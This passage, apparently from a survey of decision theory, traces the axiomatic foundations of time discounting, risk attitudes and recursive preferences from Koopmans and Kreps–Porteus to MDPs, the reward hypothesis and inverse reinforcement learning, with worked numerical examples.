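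If Ramsey was right about planners, their discount factor should be 1, but the theorems above imply a factor below 1. Peter Diamond, an economist who had worked with Koopmans, proved a result in 1965 that helps to explain the conflict. No utility function over infinite programmes can meet all three of these conditions:

- Equal treatment: swapping the consumption of two periods makes no difference.
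- Monotonicity: more in any period, with no less in the others, is better.
- Continuity, in the sense that if a series of programmes approaches a limit in each period separately, their utilities approach the utility of the limit.

The argument starts with a programme that has one unit of consumption in the first period and nothing afterwards. By equal treatment, utility stays the same if the unit moves to the second period, then to the third, and so on. But consumption in any given period is zero once the unit has moved past it, so the programmes approach one with no consumption. By continuity, the original programme then has no more utility than the one with no consumption, which contradicts monotonicity.

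Diamond's theorem does not refute Ramsey, because the kind of continuity it assumes already implies a good deal of impatience. Under it, a gain in the remote future counts as nearly the same as no gain, which a defender of equal treatment denies. Becker and Boyd describe an alternative that Lars-Gunnar Svensson found in 1980: preferences that treat periods equally, are monotonic, and are continuous under a different definition of closeness. However, no utility function represents these preferences. Someone who rejects pure time preference over an infinite future can therefore be consistent, but must give up part of the usual mathematical tools.

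There is also an ethical argument for discounting. Without it, according to the HET Website, a planner could justify destroying one generation for tiny gains that continue forever. A gain of 0.01 per period eventually adds up to more than any loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless gain of 0.01 starting next period is worth only 0.99 now, so it cannot outweigh a large present loss. But the same factor reduces a loss of 10,000 a thousand periods from now to about 0.43. Discounting protects the present generation by making distant ones almost worthless, and it is difficult to call that a requirement of rationality.

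Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, starts from Ramsey's objection to discounting and asks what should replace the discounted sum. His axioms for streams of expected rewards include monotonicity, indifference to swapping two entries, and stationarity. Another axiom requires that u be at least as good as v if u is better when both streams are cut off at every sufficiently late date. Adding the same stream to two others must also leave their ranking unchanged.

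For example, one action might yield the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … for ever, while another yields c at the first step and then the same sequence from the second. If c lies between 0 and 2, the running total of the first stream is ahead after every odd step and behind after every even step, so neither stream stays ahead. Both have a long-run average of 1, whatever the value of c. Jonsson averages the difference between the running totals. This difference alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average is 1 − c, and the agent should take the first action if c is below 1 and the second if c is above 1. A reward equal to the stream's average therefore exactly compensates for delaying the stream by one step.

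Jonsson proves that, for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, his axioms together with completeness and a continuity condition single out this "average overtaking" criterion for the streams that stationary policies generate. He limits completeness to those streams because nobody can explicitly define a ranking that obeys monotonicity and the swapping axiom and compares every pair of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

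These theorems show that stationarity is compatible with a discount rate of zero, so it does not by itself imply impatience. They also take more as given than Koopmans did, including the reward numbers and the expectations. The axiom about adding a common stream assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing whatever else the agent receives. Jonsson justifies a way of comparing reward streams, but he does not answer a critic who doubts that preferences come in the form of rewards.

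### Chance and control

Koopmans's agent chooses among programmes whose every detail it knows, whereas a policy in an MDP usually leads to a lottery over programmes. Adding the vNM axioms to Koopmans's is not enough to fill this gap. For example, suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of √D, where D is the discounted sum of a programme. Among programmes known with certainty, it always prefers the one with the higher D, so it satisfies Koopmans's axioms. It also satisfies the vNM axioms, because √D is a utility function on programmes. Suppose this agent must choose between a programme with D = 40 and a fair coin toss between programmes with D = 0 and D = 100. The coin toss has the higher expected discounted sum, 50 against 40, but the agent takes the sure programme, because √40 is about 6.3 and the expected value of √D for the coin toss is only 5. Excluding this agent requires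 a further axiom that connects time with chance. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2019) derives discounted expected utility from one such axiom, a strengthened form of stationarity.

Applying the theorem to control in an MDP raises separate problems. One could treat each state-action pair as an item of consumption, but Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that consumption can vary continuously, as an amount of money can, while many MDPs have only a handful of states and actions. Their theorem also requires preferences over every programme that eventually becomes constant. For the can-collecting robot, one such programme is to recharge a low battery at every step for ever. The robot cannot do this under any policy, because one step of recharging leaves the battery high.

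## Adding chance to preferences over time, 1975 to 2017

The agent in an MDP, unlike Koopmans's, chooses repeatedly and learns the outcomes of chance events between choices. It must rank plans such as "replace the machine if it has worn out by spring", and it must still want to follow the plan when spring comes. From the mid-1970s, operations researchers and economists looked for axioms for such rankings.

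### Planning without rewards

Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaced the numerical objective of dynamic programming with a preference relation and gave conditions under which planning backwards still finds the best sequence of decisions. In 1975 Matthew Sobel extended this "ordinal" approach to problems with no last period. He proved that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy, which uses one rule at every step, is optimal. Howard's policy improvement also still leads to better policies in this setting.

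Pitis gives a short argument of this type, which shows why the result holds without rewards. Pitis assumes that the agent's ranking of plans from a given state does not depend on the date or the past. Suppose a plan is optimal from every state. After one step, restarting the plan is at least as good as continuing it, whatever state the agent has reached. By dynamic consistency, using the plan's first rule for one step and then starting the plan is therefore at least as good as the original plan. By the same reasoning, the agent can use the first rule for two steps before starting the plan, then three, and so on. If the distant future matters little enough, using the first rule forever is also optimal.

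This justifies ignoring the date when choosing an action. It says nothing about whether the agent's goals have the form of a sum.

### The utility of a total and the utility of a history

In 1976 Stratton Jaquette applied expected utility to the total reward of an MDP. His agent maximises the expected value of −e^(−λD), where D is the discounted sum of rewards and λ > 0 measures its aversion to risk. Because this function is exponential, adding a fixed amount to D does not change how the agent ranks gambles, so the agent can ignore what it has already earned, though it must still take the date into account.

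Suppose that in every period the agent can take 4 for certain or toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Let λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent values the coin toss the same as a sure 3.80 in the first period and a sure 3.91 in the second, so it takes the 4 both times. In the third period the value rises to 4.01, and from then on the agent always tosses the coin. It switches because discounting shrinks the stakes, and this agent is less wary of smaller gambles. A payoff of 10 in the third period, for example, adds only 8.1 to D. The agent's best policy is therefore not stationary, even though nothing in its world changes. Sobel's theorem does not apply, because the ranking of plans depends on the date.

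An agent that restarted its discounting each period would face the first-period comparison every time, so it would always take the 4 and never carry out its plan to start gambling in period three. To follow that plan, the agent must remember how much time has passed.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove a general version of this fading risk aversion for smooth utility functions. Under certain conditions, an agent can come close to its best result by following its risk-sensitive policy up to some date and a stationary, risk-neutral one afterwards. They also show how much the criterion can affect behaviour in a small grid world, where an agent walks to one of six targets and rewards at more distant targets arrive later. With a discount factor of 0.8, a risk-neutral agent goes to a near target where the reward is 70 or nothing with equal chances. A moderately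 risk-averse agent using Jaquette's criterion walks further, to a target where the reward is 40 or 10. A more risk-averse agent walks even further, to a target with a certain reward of 20.

David Kreps, in work that began to appear in 1977, let utility be any function of the whole history. Backward planning still works in a problem with a last period. Start from the utility u of each complete history, then give every shorter history h, ending in state s, the value

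v(h) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) v(h,a,s′)

where the sum is over possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. The diner who dislikes repetition can plan in this way, since v may differ after fish and after meat. The price is a separate value for every history, which quickly becomes unmanageable. But the agent never has reason to abandon its plan, because it maximises the expectation of the same u at every date. Dynamic consistency alone therefore does not require a sum of rewards.

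### Learning early or late

All these agents care only about which history happens and with what probability. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, the economists Kreps and Porteus (1978) let an agent also care about when it learns which history happens.

Their objects of choice are temporal lotteries, built backwards from the last period. A lottery in the last period assigns probabilities to payoffs. A lottery one period earlier assigns probabilities to pairs of an immediate payoff z and a last-period lottery d that the agent will face next. Earlier lotteries have the same structure. To include decisions, one replaces d with a set of lotteries from which the agent will choose, and gives that set the value of its best member.

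At each date, and after each sequence of past payoffs, the agent ranks the lotteries it might face. The axioms are:

- Each ranking is complete and transitive.
- Each ranking is continuous.
- Independence holds at each date: if the agent prefers d to d′, it still prefers d when a chance event on that date might replace either of them with the same third lottery.
- Temporal consistency: the agent prefers (z, d) to (z, d′) today exactly when, having received z, it will prefer d to d′ in the next period.

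By the first three axioms, the agent has a vNM utility function at each date. By the fourth, today's utility of (z, d) must rise whenever next period's utility of d rises. The value of a lottery today is therefore

V = E[W(z, V′)]

where V′ is the value of the lottery that the agent will face next and W increases with V′. (W may also depend on the date and on past payoffs.) Nothing forces W to be a straight line in V′. The agent averages over events that resolve today and, separately, over events that resolve next period, but no axiom makes it treat a 50 per cent chance on one date as equivalent to a 50 per cent chance on the other.

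For example, suppose a coin toss, held either today or next year, will decide whether someone receives $10,000 two years from today. Let next year's value, V′, be 1 if the person then knows the money is coming and 0 if they know it is not. There is no payoff today, so W depends only on V′. A toss today leads to W(1) or W(0) with equal chances. If the toss is next year, the person will then face a gamble with a value of 0.5, which is worth W(0.5) today.

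| W(V′) | Toss today | Toss next year | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V′² | 0.50 | 0.25 | early |
| √V′ | 0.50 | 0.71 | late |
| 0.9V′ | 0.45 | 0.45 | none |

If W curves upwards (is convex), the average of its values at 0 and 1 is above its value at the midpoint, so the agent prefers to find out early. If W curves downwards (is concave), the agent prefers to find out late.

In an MDP, W(r, V′) = r + γV′, which is a straight line. Hence

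½(r + γv₁) + ½(r + γv₂) = r + γ(½v₁ + ½v₂)

and the agent is indifferent to the date of the toss. So is any agent that maximises the expected utility of whole payoff histories, including Jaquette's, so this indifference does not single out the MDP.

An MDP agent does value early information that it can use. Suppose that buying a plane ticket today gains a person 10 if a coin lands heads and loses them 6 if it lands tails. If the coin is tossed today, they buy the ticket only after heads, for an average gain of 5. If it is tossed next year, they have to buy the ticket before knowing the result, for an average gain of 2. A modeller who left the ticket out of the description might mistake this difference for a liking for early news for its own sake.

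It is debatable whether a pure liking for early news is rational. The agent with W = V′² would choose a fair coin toss for $10,000 today over a 70 per cent chance of the same money in a draw next year, because it values the toss at 0.5 and the draw at 0.7², or 0.49. It gives up 20 percentage points of probability for news it cannot use. But a year of suspense can be unpleasant, and someone who accepts worse odds to avoid it is not making a mistake about probabilities. One could count the suspense as part of the payoffs, but then an early toss and a late one no longer offer the same payoffs.

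Reinhard Selten and Robin Pope praised Kreps and Porteus's explicit treatment of timing but objected to independence at each date, because hope and worry depend on the whole gamble a person is waiting on. Replacing one branch with an equally good one can therefore change how waiting feels, which the axiom does not account for. If this is right, Kreps and Porteus still assume too much to describe every reasonable attitude to waiting.

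Their models keep the practical advantages of dynamic programming. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) extended the preferences to strategies in problems with finitely many steps and showed that these problems still have value functions.

### A discount factor that varies with the outcome

Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 kept expected utility over whole trajectories and added a stationarity condition for lotteries. The condition is that the ranking of two lotteries over futures never changes when we put the same outcome x in front of every future τ in both lotteries, making each one the trajectory (x, τ).

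The uniqueness part of the vNM theorem then does much of the work. Once x is fixed, U(x, τ) and U(τ) are both utility functions for the same ranking of lotteries over τ, so one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. The two constants in that transformation can depend on x:

U(x, τ) = R(x) + Γ(x)U(τ), with Γ(x) > 0

Koopmans's 1960 postulates put almost no restrictions on the function that combines the present with the future. Here the function must be a straight line in the utility of the future, because the agent must also rank lotteries over futures. But the discount factor may still vary with the outcome.

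The discount factor Γ varies exactly when the agent cares how outcomes in different periods depend on each other. Suppose comfort has reward R = 10 and Γ = 0.8, poverty has R = 0 and Γ = 0.9, and life lasts two periods. If one coin toss settles both periods, the expected utility is ½(10 + 0.8 × 10) + ½ × 0 = 9. If each period has its own toss, the expected utility is ½(10 + 0.8 × 5) + ½(0 + 0.9 × 5) = 9.25, so the agent prefers separate tosses. If Γ is 0.85 after either outcome, both arrangements give 9.25.

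In general, let a and b be two first outcomes and τ and σ two futures. Compare an even chance of (a, τ) or (b, σ) with an even chance of (a, σ) or (b, τ). The difference in expected utility is

½[Γ(a) − Γ(b)] × [U(τ) − U(σ)]

An agent that is always indifferent between such pairs must therefore have the same discount factor after every outcome, unless it is indifferent between all futures. This indifference is the missing condition for a constant rate, but it is hard to see why rationality would require it, since someone who prefers not to have their whole life depend on one toss has made no obvious error.

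Meyer and Epstein also concluded that Γ(x) can never exceed 1. As Pitis reconstructs the argument, it assumes that every trajectory has a utility, that these utilities are bounded, that the agent ranks arbitrary trajectories, and that it is not indifferent between all of them. A version of the proof follows the gap between two utilities. Let x* be the trajectory in which x repeats for ever. Putting x in front of x* leaves it unchanged, so for any other trajectory τ

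U(x, τ) − U(x*) = Γ(x)[U(τ) − U(x*)]

Some τ has a different utility from x*, and each further x in front of τ multiplies the gap by Γ(x). If Γ(x) were greater than 1, the gap would eventually pass any limit. At 1.1, for example, a gap of 1 would grow to about 117 after fifty repetitions. Utility is assumed to be bounded, so Γ(x) is at most 1.

The proof depends on the agent having preferences about repeating x forever. Pitis later replied that an agent need not rank trajectories that are impossible in its world.

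### Random streams and risk neutrality

In 2013 Sobel asked what follows when one applies axioms for discounting directly to random streams. His streams assign to each period a quantity, or a list of quantities, that depends on how chance turns out. They form a vector space: one can add any two of them, or multiply one by a number, and get another stream that the agent must be able to rank. He assumed four axioms:

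- Weak ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity.
- Nontriviality: the agent is not indifferent between all streams.
- Decomposition, a less familiar condition that connects the ranking with this vector structure.

Sobel derived unique discount factors from these axioms, so the agent compares streams only by their present values, which are random. He then assumed that a vNM utility function represents the ranking, and concluded that this function must be affine. The agent would therefore have to be risk neutral and rank streams by their expected present value.

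The assumption that adding the same stream to two others never changes their ranking leaves little room for risk aversion. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure 40 and a gamble that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and also between a sure 40 and a gamble that pays 100 if it lands tails. Adding the tails gamble to both sides of the first comparison makes a sure 100 as good as 40 plus the tails gamble. Adding 40 to both sides of the second makes 40 plus the tails gamble as good as a sure 80. The agent would then be indifferent between 100 and 80. To avoid this, the agent must value each gamble at a sure 50.

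A risk-averse agent will reject the supposition about adding streams, with good reason. Adding the tails gamble to the heads gamble removes all the risk, but the sure 40 has no risk to remove, so the addition should help the heads gamble more.

Sobel (2024) narrowed the conclusion. The four axioms yield a utility function that applies a linear function and then a weakly monotonic one. One can take the whole function to be linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. Without the converse, the axioms are consistent with discounting but do not imply risk neutrality.

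### Risk within a period and risk over the total

An MDP agent whose reward for consuming c is √c is averse to risk in each period's consumption, whereas an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total consumption is averse to risk in the total. The table gives their expected utilities for three plans over two periods, without discounting.

| Plan | Adds up √c | Takes √ of the total |
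|---|---|---|
| 50 in each period | 14.1 | 10 |
| 100, then 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One coin toss: 100 in both periods or 0 in both | 10 | 7.1 |

The first agent dislikes unevenness, whether over time or across chance outcomes. It is indifferent between a guaranteed feast followed by a guaranteed famine and a coin toss between two feasts and two famines. The second agent does not mind uneven consumption over time, but it dislikes an uncertain total.

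*Once Upon a Time Preference* calls the second attitude intrinsic risk aversion, and notes that the usual axioms of rational choice do not exclude it. The standard model excludes it by using a single function for attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption. The paper argues that an agent with a general attitude to risk must give up either pure time preference or some of the constraints on rationality. Jaquette's criterion illustrates this tension. Without discounting, the agent in the example above would take the sure 4 in every period, so its policy would be stationary.

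Both attitudes fit into one formula. *Stochastic impatience* (2025) assumes discounted utility when there is no risk and the expected utility axioms when there is. The agent then maximises the expected value of φ(A), where A is the discounted average of its utilities across periods and φ is increasing. The MDP is the case where φ is a straight line.

### Epstein and Zin's model and the limits of monotonicity

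In 1989 Epstein and Stanley Zin gave the two attitudes separate parameters in a recursive model. The value of consuming c now and facing an uncertain future value V′ is

V = [(1−β)c^ρ + βM^ρ]^(1/ρ), where M = (E[V′^α])^(1/α)

Here M is a certainty equivalent, the sure future value that the agent likes as much as the gamble. The parameter α controls aversion to risk, ρ controls how readily the agent trades consumption between periods, and β is the weight on the future. If α = ρ, then V^ρ = (1−β)c^ρ + βE[V′^ρ], which is an ordinary discounted sum. If α is below ρ, the agent prefers to learn the outcomes of gambles early.

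Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, observed that no existing model combined all three properties in their title. Epstein and Zin's agent keeps to its plans and separates its attitude to risk from its attitude to time, but it cares when uncertainty resolves. The MDP agent keeps to its plans and does not care when uncertainty resolves, but it does not separate the two attitudes. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) found conditions under which all three properties hold on part of the choice space.

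Epstein and Zin's model has another consequence that is harder to defend. With two equally weighted periods, ρ = 1 and α = ½, an agent cares only about the total of a stream that involves no risk. For a gamble next year, M is the square of the average square root of the payoffs. A coin toss next year will decide the outcome of both plans below.

| Plan | Now | Next year | Total | Now + M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
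| A | 40 | 0 or 64 | 40 or 104 | 40 + 16 = 56 |
| B | 0 | 36 or 100 | 36 or 100 | 0 + 64 = 64 |

Plan A gives 4 more in total whichever way the coin lands, yet the agent chooses B. The agent evaluates next year's gamble without considering that the 40 it already has under plan A would help offset a bad outcome. The uncertainty resolves on the same date under both plans, so a dislike of suspense cannot explain the choice.

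Monotonicity forbids such choices. If one plan leads to a stream at least as good as the other's in every possible outcome, the agent must like it at least as much. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci and Principi, 2023) shows that monotone, recursive preferences can be described equivalently by evaluating whole plans from the start or by working backwards step by step.

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, identified which recursive models satisfy monotonicity. Several of the models Epstein and Zin proposed do not. The proof in the *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"* shows that monotonicity requires a suitable scale of utility on which adding a constant to every outcome of a gamble adds the same constant to its certainty equivalent. Epstein and Zin's agent fails this test in the example, where adding 36 to the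 outcomes 0 and 64 raises M from 16 to 64, an increase of 48.

In the simplest case of the proof, the value of a step is u(c) + b(c)x, where x is the certainty equivalent of the future and b(c) lies between 0 and 1. If the discount factor b is constant, the certainty equivalent can be the plain average or an exponential one, −(1/k) ln E[e^(−kV′)]. The exponential version gives the "risk-sensitive" preferences that economists already used. It resembles Jaquette's criterion, but the agent applies it again at each step to the value of its future, so its aversion to risk does not fade at later dates. Such an agent prefers to learn outcomes early, because discounting has already reduced the stakes of a gamble that resolves today.

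If b varies with consumption, two plans can match in every outcome while their future values differ in scale as well as by a constant. Multiplying the future values by a factor must then multiply the certainty equivalent by the same factor, just as adding a constant to them must add that constant to it. The exponential certainty equivalent fails the first condition, and under independence at each date only the plain average meets both. This gives the recursion of Meyer and Epstein, with b as the discount factor Γ.

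Under the Kreps–Porteus axioms, monotonicity therefore allows only two kinds of agent. One is risk-sensitive and has a constant discount factor, and the other is risk-neutral in units of utility and has a discount factor that may vary. Requiring indifference to when uncertainty resolves excludes the risk-sensitive kind. Also requiring indifference between one coin toss that decides the outcomes of several periods and a separate toss for each period makes the discount factor constant, which leaves only the MDP's discounted sum of rewards. An agent of either kind that lacks one or both of these indifferences can still keep to its plans, and it never chooses a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another.

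## From tool to model of goals, 1989 to 2018

While economists looked for axioms, computer scientists adopted the MDP to describe the problem facing a learning machine, because its mathematics suited them. Some later proposed that it could express any goal. That proposal needs an argument from preferences, like the one Koopmans gave for discounted sums, but the arguments AI researchers offered before 2018 were much weaker than his.

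### Learning with Bellman's equation

Research on learning by trial and error began in psychology and at first had little contact with dynamic programming. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end using known transition probabilities, whereas a learner can only move forwards and doesn't know them. A few researchers had described learning machines as MDPs since the late 1960s, but Sutton and Barto date the full union of the two fields to Chris Watkins's work in 1989.

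Watkins's method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the action brings a reward r and leads to s′, the agent moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Suppose the can-collecting robot values recharging a low battery at 10, and its best action with a high battery at 13. Recharging brings no reward, so with γ = 0.9 the latest step gives a target of 0.9 × 13 = 11.7. If the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward this target, the estimate rises from 10 to 10.17. The robot doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because likely next states occur more often and so influence the estimate more.

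Discounting makes such methods easier to analyse. If rewards are bounded, the discounted total is finite even when the agent never stops. It also guarantees that value iteration settles down. Let TV be the values that one round produces from a guess V:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]]

Then for any two guesses V and W,

max over s of |(TV)(s) − (TW)(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|

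The rewards cancel, and neither averaging over next states nor picking the best action can widen the largest gap. For γ below 1, the Bellman operator T is therefore a contraction, so exactly one set of values satisfies V = TV, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. Shapley made the same argument, with a risk of stopping in place of discounting. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this geometric convergence with the slower, sublinear guarantees for learning from sampled steps.

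In the machine replacement problem with γ = 0.9, a starting guess of zero is wrong by up to 44.1, and the inequality guarantees an error below 0.1 after 58 rounds. With γ = 0.5, eight rounds are enough, but the best decision changes from replacing a worn machine to keeping it. A researcher has reason to like a small γ because it speeds up convergence, but that is no reason for the machine's owner to care less about next year.

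### A setting for the designer

No interest rate determines the discount factor for a robot in a maze, so designers choose it along with the rewards. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, every escape is worth 1, however long it takes, so the robot has no reason to hurry. The designer can fix this by setting the discount factor γ to 0.9, or by leaving rewards undiscounted and giving the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze.

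Both changes make a quick escape better than a slow one, but they imply different attitudes to risk. For example, if one route always takes 20 steps and another takes 5 or 40 with equal probability, the second averages 22.5 steps, so the robot penalised for each step prefers the first. The discounting robot values the first route at 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, and the second at the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.9³⁹, or about 0.34, so it prefers the second. A designer who only wanted the robot to get out quickly has also set its attitude to risk without noticing.

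In the 2018 edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto questioned whether γ belongs in the statement of some problems. They considered tasks that never end and have too many states for the agent to value each one separately. One way to score a policy is to average its discounted values over the states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. This average equals r/(1 − γ), where r is the policy's average reward per step, because every reward counts once in full, once multiplied by γ, once by γ², and so on.

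The replacement problem confirms this. With γ = 0.5, always replacing a worn machine gives values of 12.8 for a good machine and −1.6 for a worn one. Under this policy the firm has a good machine two thirds of the time, so the average value is 8, or 4/(1 − 0.5). Never replacing gives an average of 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. On this average, replacing scores higher at every discount factor, even though an owner who starts with a worn machine and discounts at 0.5 should keep it. Sutton and Barto concluded that in such problems γ becomes a parameter of the solution method, whereas for Koopmans it described the agent's impatience.

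### The reward hypothesis

In 1992 Sutton called reinforcement learning "the whole AI problem in a microcosm" (quoted in Abel and Herrmann's 2025 university lecture, *Reinforcement Learning*). In 2004 he stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) credit the hypothesis to both Sutton and Michael Littman in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, and Sutton and Barto also acknowledge Littman in their textbook for suggesting it.

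The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues explain that if he was right, and if the hypothesis is right that every goal is a matter of maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

Sutton and Barto supported the hypothesis with examples. A designer can reward a walking robot for moving forward, a robot in a maze for leaving it, and a chess program for winning. Reinforcement learning also had practical successes, such as Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, which combined it with a neural network and learned to play far better than any earlier program. But the rules of backgammon determine who wins, as Sears's accounts determined its profit, so the program's success is evidence for the learning method and only weak evidence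 about goals that nobody has yet expressed as numbers.

Sutton and Barto acknowledge that a goal such as being a useful household assistant is hard to translate into rewards. Designers often adjust a reward by trial and error, as control engineers adjust their cost functions, and judge the resulting behaviour by a standard they had before they chose the reward. Experiments by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto show that an agent with limited time or information can sometimes serve its designer's goal better by maximising a reward that differs from that goal. Animals, for instance, cannot observe the nutritional value of most foods, but evolution has given them a liking for certain tastes, which helps to produce the right behaviour without specifying the goal.

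### Stationary preferences and sums

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig assumed that an agent's preferences over sequences of states are stationary, as Koopmans had assumed for programmes of consumption. They claimed that this leaves only two ways to assign utility to a sequence, a plain sum of rewards and a discounted sum. University courses have taught this claim as a theorem, sometimes for sequences of rewards instead of states.

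The claim is false as stated. Each agent in the table below has stationary preferences, because putting the same state in front of two sequences doesn't change how the agent ranks them. But none maximises a plain sum or a sum with a constant discount factor. The right-hand column gives the condition from Koopmans's work that excludes each agent.

| How the agent ranks sequences | Condition that excludes it |
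|---|---|
| By long-run average reward | Sensitivity: the first step must sometimes matter |
| By R(s) plus Γ(s) times the utility of what follows, where Γ is positive and varies with the state | Trade-offs between the first two steps must not depend on later ones |
| By discounted injuries, with discounted profit only breaking ties | Continuity |

The second agent is the biggest problem for the argument because it can satisfy even Koopmans's 1960 postulates. Only his stronger 1972 condition excludes it.

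A further problem with the version for sequences of rewards is that it cannot show that an agent should add up the numbers it receives, because an agent that maximises the discounted sum of the square roots of its rewards also has stationary preferences.

A ranking of sequences also does not settle how to rank gambles between them, since an agent may still rank gambles by the average square root of the discounted sum. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* points out that the treatment of utility theory in Russell and Norvig's own book counts maximising the expected value of a non-linear utility function as rational. The book's chapter on MDPs leaves out non-linear utility.

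### A reward for every policy

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell worked backwards from observed behaviour to the rewards that could explain it. They took the states, transition probabilities, discount factor and policy as known, and characterised every reward function that makes the policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when its action in every state leads to at least as high an expected next value as any other action, with values calculated under that policy.

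Any observed policy is optimal for some reward, because if every state has the same reward, all policies are equally good. Ng and Russell recognised that such a reward explains nothing, so they added criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring those that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives.

Sometimes no reward function captures the diner's preferences. Suppose the diner alternates between fish and meat, and the state is the current dish. The diner chooses meat after fish, so meat must have at least as high a value as fish. The diner also chooses fish after meat, so the reverse also holds. The two values, and therefore the two rewards, must be equal. Any rewards that make alternating optimal therefore also make eating fish every day optimal, even though the diner dislikes doing that.

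Rewards that depend on both state and action avoid this difficulty. For any policy that depends only on the state, a reward of 1 for each action it chooses and 0 for every other action makes that policy strictly optimal. The drawback is in how these rewards value the other policies. The table compares policies for the can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9, assuming it always searches when its battery is high. It gives the value of starting with a low battery, under the designer's rewards and under rewards of 1 for copying the best policy.

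| Action when low | Designer's rewards | Reward of 1 for copying |
|---|---|---|
| recharge | 12.4 | 10 |
| wait | 10 | 0 |
| search | 6.25 | 4.5 |

Both sets of rewards rank recharging first, but they rank searching and waiting differently. Searching with a low battery eventually brings a rescue and a full charge, after which the robot can again earn 1 for searching, so searching ranks above waiting under the second set of rewards. If the charging station breaks, a robot with those rewards will keep running its battery flat, although its designer would much prefer it to wait.

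Pitis called Ng and Russell's result the only theoretical justification he knew for assuming that MDPs can represent complex preferences. The support is weak because a representation theorem has to reproduce the agent's whole ranking, including its choices between second-best options, and exclude some rankings as irrational. Ng and Russell's result reproduces only the agent's best policy and excludes no policy of the kind it covers. Pitis showed that even a reward that also reproduces the best policy's exact value can reverse the order of worse policies.

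### Beliefs from rewards

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, used axioms to justify a different part of the model. They took rewards as given and asked why a rational agent should have probabilities. Their agent considers contracts, each of which lists a reward for every possible outcome of an event. They assumed that:

- The agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
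- A contract x is acceptable exactly when its reverse, −x, is rejectable.
- Adding acceptable contracts, or multiplying them by positive numbers, gives an acceptable contract.
- A contract that can never lose is acceptable, and one that always loses is not.

They proved from these axioms that the agent behaves as if it had a unique probability for each outcome. It accepts a contract if its expected reward is positive and rejects it if negative.

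Suppose an agent finds a contract that pays 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry both acceptable and rejectable. The agent must then assign rain a probability of 1/4, since 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0. At that probability, a second contract, which pays −2 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, has an expected reward of 0.25. If the agent rejected the second contract, it would have to accept the reverse, which pays 2 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. Six copies of this reverse contract and five copies of the reverse of the first contract together lose 3 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. The agent would therefore have to accept a certain loss, which the last axiom forbids.

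Sunehag and Hutter extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and maximise their total reward over a fixed number of steps. Such an agent implicitly assigns probabilities to future observations, given its past and the actions it plans. These probabilities may depend on the whole history, so the theorem does not imply that the world is Markov.

It also assumes what a general justification of the MDP would have to prove about rewards. The axiom about adding and multiplying contracts makes the agent risk-neutral in units of reward. If it accepts a bet of 3 for heads and −2 for tails, it must accept the same bet at a million times the stakes. A cautious person may refuse the larger bet if the rewards are money. The axiom is easier to accept if the rewards already measure utility, but then something else must justify the utilities. Even the probabilities depend on the agent having an opinion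 about every possible contract. Sunehag and Hutter note that someone who only wants a pizza on time may only need to believe that one company is punctual more often than another.

### Discount factors for transitions

Meanwhile, practical work was moving away from a constant discount factor. Some tasks, such as a game of chess, divide into episodes, and others continue indefinitely. Sutton and Barto joined the two by treating the end of an episode as entry into a final state where the agent stays for ever and earns nothing. In 2017 Martha White proposed a more flexible method, which lets the discount factor depend on the transition from one state to the next. The agent then maximises the expected value of

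R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + …

where γ₁ belongs to the first transition, γ₂ to the second, and so on.

In the maze, the designer can give the transition from the exit back to the entrance a discount factor of 0 and every other transition 0.9. The robot then runs the maze repeatedly in one continuing process, but rewards from later runs do not affect its choices in the current one. The discount factor has to depend on the transition because the robot may also wander back to the entrance in the middle of a run, and the rewards that follow should still count.

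Bowling and colleagues later adopted this scheme to cover the different sums the reward hypothesis might refer to. A discount factor of 1 on every transition gives total or average reward, a constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a factor of 0 on some transitions separates episodes.

White let the discount factor vary between 0 and 1 and analysed the convergence of standard algorithms with a varying discount. She did this for practical reasons, so that one formalism could describe many tasks and the same algorithms could solve them. She did not derive the varying discount from preferences, but Meyer and Epstein had already derived a discount of the same form from axioms for lotteries over time.

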